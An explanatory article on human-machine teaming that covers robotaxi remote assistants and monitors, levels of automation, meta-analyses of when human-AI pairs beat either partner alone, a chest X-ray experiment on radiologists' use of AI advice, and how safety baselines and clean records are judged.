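# Human-machine teaming: when people should stay in or leave the loop with autonomous systems

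## The roles people keep in automated systems

Human-machine teaming is the practice of dividing a task between people and automated systems that work toward the same goal. Engineers and psychologists study it in aircraft, hospitals, mines, weapons and road vehicles. Much of their work is about deciding whether a person should keep working alongside a system or the system should run without one. A driverless taxi, for example, has nobody at the wheel, but many people still have jobs connected to it.

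Waymo runs such taxis in a number of American cities. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles at the end of November 2026, when the company recalled all of them. The software does all the steering, braking and moment-to-moment deciding, so the taxis have no human driver. At Tesla, people still drive occasionally. Its remote staff may drive a stuck robotaxi at no more than 10 mph, and only when everything else has failed, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, who questioned seven companies in 2026 about their remote operators.

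A monitor is a person who watches an automated system to catch its failures. In a robotaxi under test, the monitor sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo had removed monitors from the cars that carry its passengers, but brought them back for freeway driving after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a construction closure and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo then suspended public freeway rides everywhere and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

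Remote assistants instead advise the software when it requests help. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to an assistant in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. The assistant supplies information or suggests a path, and the software uses the suggestion or discards it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Those cars covered more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant worked. An assistant could not watch that many cars, and Waymo says that none try to. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, described much the same arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks and likened the assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

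All seven companies use these people, but none would tell Markey's staff how often they step in, so it is hard to say how much of the driving depends on them. Waymo says that its software resolves most requests before an answer arrives, and that requests per mile have fallen. Both claims may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check them without the counts.

Auditors have a role further removed from the car. Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, to examine its remote assistance and its safety case, which is the documented argument that the cars are safe enough to drive without a person on board. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors interviewed staff, spent several days at a remote assistance site and confirmed that the company follows the relevant guidelines. The guideline for remote assistance came from an industry consortium to which Aurora belongs. An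 audit against it can establish that a company follows good procedure, but not how often remote assistants give the cars wrong advice.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation describe these positions with the image of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides and acts. A person is *in the loop* when the system's decision takes effect only after the person acts or approves. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. People are *out of the loop* when none of them can intervene in time, so that they can only set limits beforehand and review afterwards. Bonnie Docherty drew much the same lines for weapons in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch. (Machine-learning engineers also use "human in the loop" for the people who help to build a model, which is a separate matter.)

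Whether a person is in or out of the loop depends on the decision, so one person can have several roles with the same vehicle. May Mobility runs small driverless fleets, and its assistants can approve a manoeuvre that a vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, according to the company's reply to Markey. The assistant is in the loop for that manoeuvre, but out of the loop for the vehicle's response if a child runs into the road a second later.

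The role a person can keep depends a good deal on speed. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins pointed out that delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed covers about 31 metres in a second, so it travels less than five metres during Waymo's typical one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds from its American centres. The person adds more delay, because they have to look at the picture, understand it and answer. Waymo told the senator that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". A faster network would not put the assistant on the loop for an emergency stop, and Waymo does not claim that it would, since its software alone handles collision avoidance.

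When a company removes the driver from a car, people usually still work elsewhere in the system, mostly in slower roles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described robotaxis and self-driving trucks as typically having many remote overseers. An onboard monitor has to react within a second or so, and a remote assistant within several. The California regulators' order took effect six days after the cars entered the construction closure, and an audit takes months. All of these people can correct problems, but only the onboard monitor has a chance of preventing an imminent crash.

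### Lists, levels and teams

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) traces the debate among engineers over which tasks to give people and which to give machines back to 1951. That year, a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what each does better. Engineers still call it Fitts' list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, machines are better at speed, steady power, consistency, literal memory, deductive calculation and working through many channels at once. People are better at reasoning inductively, remembering principles and strategies, recovering from errors, and coping with variation and noise.

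Parts of the list are out of date. It describes machines as poor at recognising patterns, which is no longer true in general, since a fleet now drives millions of miles a week using cameras, radar and lidar. Other parts remain surprisingly accurate. Cummings gave a traffic officer's hand gestures as an example of something that seems simple but would be extremely difficult for driverless cars. Twelve years later, the recall that Rivers reported was partly due to Waymo's cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

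Critics' deeper complaint was that the list invites substitution. If either the person or the machine is listed as better in every row, the engineer gives the job to that one and never asks how the two might do it together. Cummings adds that this suits the training of many control engineers, who regard the person as a disturbance that good design should remove.

Levels of automation were an attempt to classify systems more finely than the loop positions do. Textbooks usually credit the ten-step scale to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who published it in 1978. It ranks systems by who has the authority to decide, and it matches the loop positions fairly well, though the match is less certain in the middle of the scale.

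| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one suggestion | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | On the loop, if the time is long enough to judge |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop if the person can still stop or reverse the action, otherwise out |
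| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

Rating a whole system at a single level can mislead, though. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later applied the ten levels separately to perceiving, thinking and acting. This helps describe May Mobility's vehicles, whose software perceives and steers without human involvement but needs an assistant's approval, at level 5, for one unusual choice of manoeuvre. The scale also drew the same objection as the 1951 list, that it concentrates on who holds authority and offers little guidance on how a person and a computer might cooperate.

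Teaming is the later answer to that objection. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, define human-autonomy teaming as the interdependent collaboration of people and autonomous agents, with distinct roles and shared goals. Interdependent means that each side needs what the other does. They rate such teams high on both autonomy and human involvement. The ten-step scale cannot represent that combination, because each step up gives more to the computer and less to the person. They also expect a good team to have a shared mental model, meaning a common understanding of the task and of who does what.

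Cummings uses the 2009 landing of a US Airways jet on the Hudson River as an example. The captain weighed the nearby airports against the water and chose the water. Meanwhile, the Airbus's flight computers trimmed the aircraft, calculated the best glide speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find difficult to hold by hand. The example is persuasive, but one well-known success doesn't show how often the partnership works. A Waymo car and an assistant depend on each other much less. They exchange a question and an answer, and then the assistant returns to the pool and takes a request from another vehicle.

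### What automation leaves for people to do

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who had studied the operators of industrial processes, made the best-known argument about these leftover roles in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to do the rest and watch over the machine. The remaining parts are often difficult, and many come up rarely. The machine now does the everyday work that used to keep the operator in practice, so the operator faces the hardest moments of the job with less experience than operators of the old manual plant had. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than their predecessors did. She also thought that watching a machine is exhausting in itself, and later experiments have tested how well people can do it.

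Cummings gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice disturbed its speed-sensing system and the pilots received false information. In her reading, they could not cope with the uncertainty because they had never gained the knowledge or expertise to do so. She considers a pilot who has dealt with many system failures more of an expert than one who has flown thousands of hours without any, which is the kind of pilot good automation produces.

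Robotaxi companies partly address the loss of driving skill by designing the system so that nobody ever has to take over the driving. Where that works, it matters less that people are out of practice at the wheel. An assistant who serves 43 cars also sees far more odd situations than a monitor in one car would, and so gets some of the practice that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. But the problem remains for rare tasks. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph. When the company wrote the letter, in February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training, so the first person to use it on the road will have only rehearsed it, and will probably have traffic coming up behind the car.

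### Baseline, reliance, fallback and redundancy

Any decision about these roles requires a *baseline*, the level of performance against which people judge a system. Waymo told Markey that over their first 127 million driverless miles its cars were in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Those drivers are the baseline, and the figure is the company's own. California's regulators judged the same cars by whether they stay out of closed work zones, which a fleet can fail to do even if it has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

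*Reliance* is how far a person acts on a system's output or leaves the system running. An assistant who approved every manoeuvre that a May Mobility vehicle proposed, without studying the camera picture, would be relying on the vehicle completely. A system can also depend on a person. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company had assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that this safeguard can fail, though not how often.

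A *fallback* is the person or machine that takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Interiano explained that if no assistant answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey's staff objected that such arrangements assume a vehicle in trouble can reach the roadside without advice. That objection seems fair, since the request may be about the obstacle blocking the vehicle's way.

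Waymo's cars carry duplicate computers and sensors. This is *redundancy*, which means having more components than a function needs so that it survives if some of them fail. The companies also apply the word to people. Waymo's letter calls the assistants' advice "a helpful safety redundancy", and Tesla's reply describes remote driving as a redundancy measure. On that view, a person is one more backup, and a company could in principle replace the person with another computer. Whether it should depends on whether the person still improves the result, now that the machine does most of the work and does much of it better, and on whether redundant machines can replace what the person did, including the parts of the job that nobody wrote down.

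## When a person and a machine together do better than either alone

Researchers judge human-machine teams by two standards. *Augmentation* means the person does better with the machine than alone. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means the pair does better than either one alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, because someone who is poor at a task can improve a lot with a good machine even if the pair does worse than the machine alone.

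A hospital considering diagnostic software needs to know about augmentation, meaning whether doctors do better with the software than without it. To decide whether the software still needs a doctor, the hospital also needs to know how well the software does alone, which many studies never measure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial that did. Goh and colleagues gave some doctors GPT-4, a language model, to help with diagnostic reasoning. Those doctors had a median score of 76%, against 74% for doctors without it, a gap that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' scores by themselves would have suggested that the model was weak at diagnosis, but its own score suggests that the doctors made poor use of it.

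Waymo claims that its cars have 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This figure also doesn't show what the remote assistants contribute, because it includes no comparison with the same cars running without them.

The decision to remove a person depends on whether the pair does better than the machine alone. Synergy is a stricter test, because the pair must also do better than the person alone. Suppose a person gets 90% of cases right, a machine 70% and the pair 85%. There is no synergy, since the person would do better without the machine, but removing the person would still lower accuracy by 15 percentage points. The two tests give the same result when the machine is the stronger partner, which is usually the case when anyone considers running it alone.

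In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define the standard for synergy by comparing errors. Over a set of cases with known answers, the pair's error must be smaller than both the person's and the machine's. Nobody can calculate this until the true answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whose judgment to trust about a current patient. Synergy is a fair test of whether a person adds accuracy, but it is purely relative. A person who is right 40% of the time and a machine that is right 45% of the time would show synergy by reaching 50% together, which would still be too inaccurate for a hospital to use.

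### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. Out of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects.

The experiments scored people on very different tasks, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each effect to a common unit, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a slight correction for small samples. A g of zero means no difference between the averages. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 puts the average member of the better group ahead of about 69% of the other group.

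Pairs did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). That result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair outperformed the person by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54.

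Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with a study that varied the task but kept the screen layout, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, little better than guessing. With the AI they reached 69%, so their changes to its answers lowered accuracy by four points. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. If the people's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the birds, so the participants must have chosen between the two answers fairly well.

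Vaccaro and colleagues offer the explanation that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This ability mattered a great deal because the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in more than 95% of the systems they studied. However, the experiments were not designed to test this hypothesis. Choosing the stronger partner after seeing the results also biases the comparison slightly against the pair, because the better of two noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck. Still, it would be surprising if luck accounted for a g of -0.54.

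Results varied widely around the average of -0.23. I², the share of this variation that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, was 97.7%, so the average predicts very little about any particular job. Some of the variation came from the type of task. When people chose from fixed options, pairs did worse by an average of 0.27. Pairs gained 0.19 in tasks where people created something open-ended, such as text or an image, but that figure came from only 34 effects and its confidence interval included zero. Most decisions to remove a person from a car, a scanner or a control room concern tasks with fixed options.

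### The 2026 update

Most of those experiments used older AI, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, found the same pattern, even though generative AI can discuss a case and answer questions about its advice. The analysis used an almost entirely new set of studies, and its run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = -0.35).

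The confidence interval for the new figure runs from -0.52 to -0.18 and overlaps most of the old one, so the update does not show that pairs are getting worse. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to -0.20. The update does show that generative AI has not eliminated the loss, at least in the published experiments. The team included only peer-reviewed papers, and since peer review is slow, many of the systems in those papers were probably well behind the best available by October 2026. Stronger AI would make the machine the better partner on more tasks.

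The synergy figure comes from 171 effects in 54 experiments, a much narrower base than the headline total suggests, while the augmentation figure draws on 451 experiments. About seven in eight of the experiments therefore cannot show the effect of removing the person. The rest may be unusual, because experimenters are more likely to test the AI alone on tasks it can complete alone, and those are the tasks where a person is easiest to spare. That bias matters less for deciding whether to remove a person than for learning about AI at work in general.

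The gain of 0.46 found in 2024, when the person was stronger than the AI, did not clearly reappear in the new data. Pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, a pair that beats the person has done better than either alone, so the earlier gain may not carry over to generative AI. The bird photographs show that such a gain is possible, but it may not be typical.

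Pairs did better on both standards in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task than in experiments where they did not split the work. One likely reason is that nobody has to decide whose answer to believe. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to mean much. The larger set of experiments makes the benefit of dividing the work more credible. But the larger analysis included many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and tasks that split neatly may suit pairs for other reasons. An organisation might also be able to divide whole cases between people and machines, but that raises the question of how to withdraw people from the loop.

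Similarly, adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no significant difference in the 2024 results but was associated with larger augmentation in the 2026 results. That is useful if the person is staying in the loop anyway, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not report that explanations helped pairs beat the better partner working alone.

AI agents did nearly all of the review. Starting from an initial set of papers, they followed citations in both directions and gathered 15,495 records. An OpenAI model screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A stronger one read those papers, kept 420 and extracted the numbers. The process can run again whenever new studies appear, which is an advantage in a field where the machines change every few months.

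It also adds a source of error that a conventional review doesn't have. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had an Anthropic model recheck 30 random papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Finding no mistakes in 30 papers is reassuring, but the true rate could still be nearly one paper in ten, and models from different companies can miss the same mistakes. The agreement with the 2024 result, which human reviewers produced from different studies, is probably the better reason to believe the new one.

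### Two safe plans can make an unsafe one

Robotics researchers had already met this problem in machines that share the controls with a person. Trautman (2017), in *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming*, argued that a team should never do worse than either of its members would alone, however complicated the surroundings, however unreliable the machine and however badly its designers have understood the person. In the meta-analyses' terms, synergy should never fall below zero, but in both of them the average pair's synergy does.

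Trautman blames the way designers combine the two decisions. Many systems use *linear blending*, which means that at each moment they carry out a weighted average of the person's command and the machine's. Suppose a person in a powered wheelchair steers left around a pillar while the software steers right. With equal weights, the wheelchair goes straight into the pillar. Better software or a better driver wouldn't help, because each had already chosen a safe path.

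Trautman treats switching as a special case of the same method, in which one partner has a weight of one and the other has a weight of zero. Commercial autopilots work this way. Switching would avoid the pillar, but it ignores what the partner without control knows. Trautman imagines a robot and a person steering together through a crowd that is waiting for a lift. The robot's best route is to the right. When the lift bell rings, the person understands that the crowd is about to move and the left is now clear, but the robot can't interpret the bell. A system that leaves the robot in charge misses the better route on the left.

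Trautman's alternative is to predict the paths of the person, the machine and everyone around them jointly, then act on the most probable combination. The person's steering then counts as evidence about what will happen, instead of being averaged with the machine's. The wheelchair would go left or right, never down the middle. Trautman reports a proof that blending can make the team do worse than its better member whenever there is more than one good way to go, and that his method avoids this in a variety of circumstances. But the lift example is a thought experiment, and he acknowledges that a general guarantee needs further work. It is hard to see how any team could promise to match its better member in every case, since it would need a way to tell who was right.

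### Counting the same evidence twice

In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person read the machine's advice and made the final decision, with no software combining the two judgments. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how such a person can misuse good advice without being careless or stubborn.

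Suppose that one patient in a thousand has a disease, and that a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%. But if both flag the patient because of the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag adds almost nothing, and the probability stays close to 6.5%. A doctor who believes the higher figure in that case has counted the shadow twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

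In the model, a person has to estimate an unknown number. The person and the machine each see some of a pool of clues about it, and each averages the clues they see. *Precision* measures how good an estimate is. It equals one divided by the variance of the estimate's errors, and it rises in proportion to the number of clues. The *prior* is the estimate anyone would make before seeing any clues, and it has its own precision. *Overlap*, written λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The *loss* is the average squared error, so lower is better.

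Write p for the precision of the prior, h for the person's and m for the machine's, and let T = p + h + m. The person knows how precise the machine is but treats its advice as independent evidence. The three losses are then:

- Person alone: 1/(p + h)
- Machine alone: 1/(p + m)
- Person with the machine's advice: 1/T + 2λm/T²

In the formula for the pair, 1/T is the loss the person and machine would have if they shared no clues. The added term is the extra loss from overlap, which arises because shared clues add no new information and because the person counts them twice.

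Amin and colleagues derive two thresholds from these formulas. The advice improves on the person alone once the machine's precision m exceeds

(p + h)(2λ − 1).

If the person already has fewer than half of the machine's clues, this number is negative and any machine helps. If they have more than half, a weak machine makes them worse, because they treat old information as new. The machine alone does better than the pair once m exceeds

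[h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] / 4λ.

If the augmentation threshold is the lower of the two thresholds, the pair is best when the machine's precision lies between them. With p and h both set to 1 and an overlap of 0.25, the pair is best until the machine's precision reaches about 2.56 times the person's. At an overlap of 0.5, that limit falls to about 1.41. At 0.67, the pair is best only between 0.68 and about 1.10, because the machine's advice does harm below that range and the machine does better alone above it. Above an overlap of 0.75, the pair is never best, and whichever of the two is more precise should work alone.

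### A better machine, and a person who no longer helps

If the overlap is 0.5 and the machine's precision is 1.2, T is 3.2 and the pair's loss is 1/3.2 + 1.2/3.2², or 0.430. The table compares this loss with the alternatives, and with the loss for a better machine whose precision is 1.8.

| Who decides | Loss at machine precision 1.2 | Loss at machine precision 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
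| Machine alone | 0.455 | 0.357 |
| Person with advice, counting shared clues twice | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| Person with advice, weighing it correctly | 0.412 | 0.355 |

With the better machine, the pair's score improves from 0.430 to 0.388 (lower is better). But the person, who improved the weaker machine's result, makes the better machine's result worse. Looking only at augmentation would not reveal this change.

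Part of the reason is that the machine now has most of the person's clues. At an overlap of 0.5, it has 60% of them when its precision is 1.2 and 90% when its precision is 1.8. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends on the field of work and stays roughly constant as machines improve, provided that the machines keep using the same kinds of data. If they are right, and people keep using advice in the same way, every field eventually reaches the point where the machine does better alone. A new sensor, or a change in what people pay attention to, could alter the overlap and shift that point.

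That conclusion depends entirely on the person's mistake. A person who knew the overlap and allowed for it would never make the machine's result worse, and would improve it if they had at least one clue the machine lacked. Amin and colleagues therefore expect that training people would raise the threshold at which the machine should work alone. An interface that separates what is new in the machine's advice from what the person has already seen could also raise it. Developers could help too, by training the machine to predict what people miss.

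The bottom row of the table suggests that this might not achieve much. At a precision of 1.8, correct weighing brings the loss down to 0.355, against 0.357 for the machine alone, an improvement of less than 1%. To get that improvement, the person would have to give the machine's estimate nine times as much weight as their own, while the person who double-counts gives it only 1.8 times as much. Someone whose job is to check a machine would find it strange to defer to it so heavily, and an employer might question whether the checking was useful. Ferrario and colleagues complain that researchers usually report synergy as a yes or no, without its size or the time, training and effort it requires. This example would count as synergy, even though the gain is too small to matter much.

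The model is also simpler than any workplace, with one number to estimate, one kind of mistake and a person who never learns from experience. Finding the thresholds for a real job requires measuring the overlap, which Amin and colleagues leave to future work.

### Radiologists and a machine that read the same X-rays

The best available test of this kind of double counting used chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists past cases from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results), both, or neither. The AI, an academic system from 2019, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories.

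Radiologists vary a lot in skill, so the researchers compared each one's performance across conditions, using three designs. Most radiologists read 15 patients in each condition and never saw a patient twice. Another 33, at a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Each design has a weakness, such as radiologists remembering a patient or doing better on a second look, but the results were similar across all three.

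To score the answers, the researchers had five experienced chest specialists judge every case and used their average opinion as the standard. This is reasonable because many chest conditions have no definitive test, but it means that "accuracy" here is agreement with experts. The results held up when the researchers built the standard in other ways.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of rating a random patient with the condition as more likely to have it than a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. A calculation that optimally combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own reached 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions evidently contained information that the AI's lacked.

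Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. With the AI, gains in some cases offset losses in others. Its advice helped when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. An uncertain prediction could evidently lead a radiologist away from a correct answer.

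Agarwal and colleagues then estimated which mistakes would produce this pattern. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. In this analysis, underweighting alone could not have made anyone less accurate, because it moves a person toward the right answer but not far enough. Treating the prediction as independent can make a person less accurate, because it can lead them to adjust too far.

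This fits the model of Amin and colleagues well. The AI was stronger than most of the radiologists, and both were reading the same image, so their information probably overlapped a lot. Under those conditions, the model predicts that the pair will seldom do better than either alone. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that the best policy would give most patients to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amin and colleagues cite an earlier version of the experiment as a reason for assuming that people double-count. The radiologists also discounted the AI, unlike the person in the model, and nobody measured the overlap directly. The experiment therefore supports the model's mechanism but can't confirm its thresholds.

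The radiologists double counted despite their training. Before they began, they received written instructions and a video, saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to pass a comprehension test. The materials told them that the AI used only the X-ray. About 60% had worked with AI tools before, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought this one was inaccurate. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. General familiarity with a machine is evidently not enough to stop double counting. Training would probably have to show people, case by case, how much of the machine's advice repeats what they have already seen.

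Agarwal and colleagues estimate that many more patients would be best served by a radiologist with the AI if radiologists could learn to combine its predictions correctly with their own judgment. The ideal combination raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.88, and the radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. Paying for that time might be well worth it for a cancer but poor value for a routine check.

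## What performance to expect, and how to show it has been reached

The chest X-ray experiment suggested that a hospital would do best to leave many patients to the AI alone. The hospital would first have to decide how accurate the AI must be, then find out whether it is that accurate without a radiologist to correct it. Regulators and companies judge machines against four main baselines, and a machine can meet some but not others.

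### Four baselines for one machine

An *absolute* baseline is a fixed failure rate set without reference to human performance. Engineers use it for equipment such as the computers that fly an aircraft. The *average human* baseline is the record of everyone who does the job now, including those who do it drunk or half asleep. The *careful and competent human* baseline leaves those people out. The *present team* baseline is the combined record of the system and the person who currently watches it.

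An imaginary robotaxi would have 10 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. This figure and those below are invented.

| Baseline | Crashes per 100 million miles | Does the robotaxi pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | 1 | No |
| Average human driver | 20 | Yes |
| Careful and competent driver | 12 | Yes |
| The same robotaxi with a monitor | 8 | No |

The company could truthfully advertise half the crash rate of human drivers even though removing the monitors had made its own cars 25% more dangerous. The present team is the obvious comparison when deciding whether to remove a person. But that comparison doesn't always settle the decision, because monitors are expensive and limit how many cars a company can run. In this example, each 100 million miles taken over from average drivers prevents 12 crashes with monitors and 10 without. If dropping the monitors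 let the company replace more than 1.2 times as much human driving, total crashes would be lower than with monitors.

Britain has chosen the careful and competent driver as its benchmark for automated vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads will be safer than they would otherwise be. That section of the Act is not yet in force. In June 2026 the government published draft principles for consultation in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" such drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one.

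The department considered including a numerical target in the draft, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because British trials will be too small to test such a target for some years, local collision records are patchy, and crash statistics become available only after the regulator has allowed the cars on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks and responding safely to instructions from the emergency services. Dutch regulators are considering something similar for automated lane keeping, using as their benchmark a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

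Behaviour tests can find some faults before anyone gets hurt. A good examiner would look for problems like Waymo's trouble with construction closures and police hand signals. But it is harder to accept the department's reasoning that if each vehicle behaves carefully, the vehicles together will be as safe as careful drivers. Average drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious-injury crash about once in five million miles, and no examiner will watch a car for that long. A car could also behave carefully in every test and still fail badly in a situation nobody thought to include.

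Checking the standard against crash records would also be difficult, because nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers. Waymo tests its software in simulated conflicts against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. Police can count the crashes of sober, attentive drivers, at least roughly, but Waymo says it cannot turn its model into a crash rate because there are no good figures for how many miles people drive in that state.

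### Why supervised miles are a poor guide

A company with a human monitor in every car has a record of how the car and monitor perform together. That record is not evidence of how the car would perform alone, because each time the monitor takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next. It might have braked half a second later, or it might have hit a cyclist.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes how developers analyse each intervention afterwards to judge what the car would have done without it and whether it would have crashed. Doing this in simulation also requires modelling how other road users would have reacted to the car.

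Small errors in this reconstruction can greatly change the estimated number of crashes. For example, monitors might take over 1,000 times in ten million miles, and the simulator might show that the car would have crashed in 20 of those cases. If it wrongly clears just 1% of the other 980, the true number is about 30, or 50% more. Counting interventions without reconstructing them is worse, because nervous monitors take over more often than inattentive ones, which makes the same car look less safe.

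Researchers can test software that reads X-rays by running it alone on old cases and comparing its answers with those of specialists, because its prediction doesn't change the X-ray. When the machine's actions change what happens next, as in driving, only unsupervised operation provides direct evidence of unsupervised performance. It is presumably sensible to use simulation to decide when a small unsupervised trial is acceptable, and then to rely on the trial.

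### What a clean record proves

Even a perfect unsupervised record proves less than people tend to assume. If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

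p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, 1,000 trials would pass without failure less than 5% of the time. The bound assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same, so the old record is weaker evidence after a major software update.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. At the four million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering early in 2026, that distance would take about 16 months.

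Requiring a record with no deaths is also a harsh test, since a much safer fleet would often fail it. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles. A fleet half as deadly would average 1.5 deaths over the same distance, and would have none only 22% of the time. Even a fleet 80% safer than human drivers would have none only 55% of the time.

A company can instead allow some deaths in the test and drive more miles. If it allows one death, it needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim. If it allows ten, it needs about 1.6 billion miles, but a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would then pass about three times in four. The company has to fix both the mileage and the permitted number of deaths before it starts, because otherwise it could wait for a lucky stretch, stop there and report that result.

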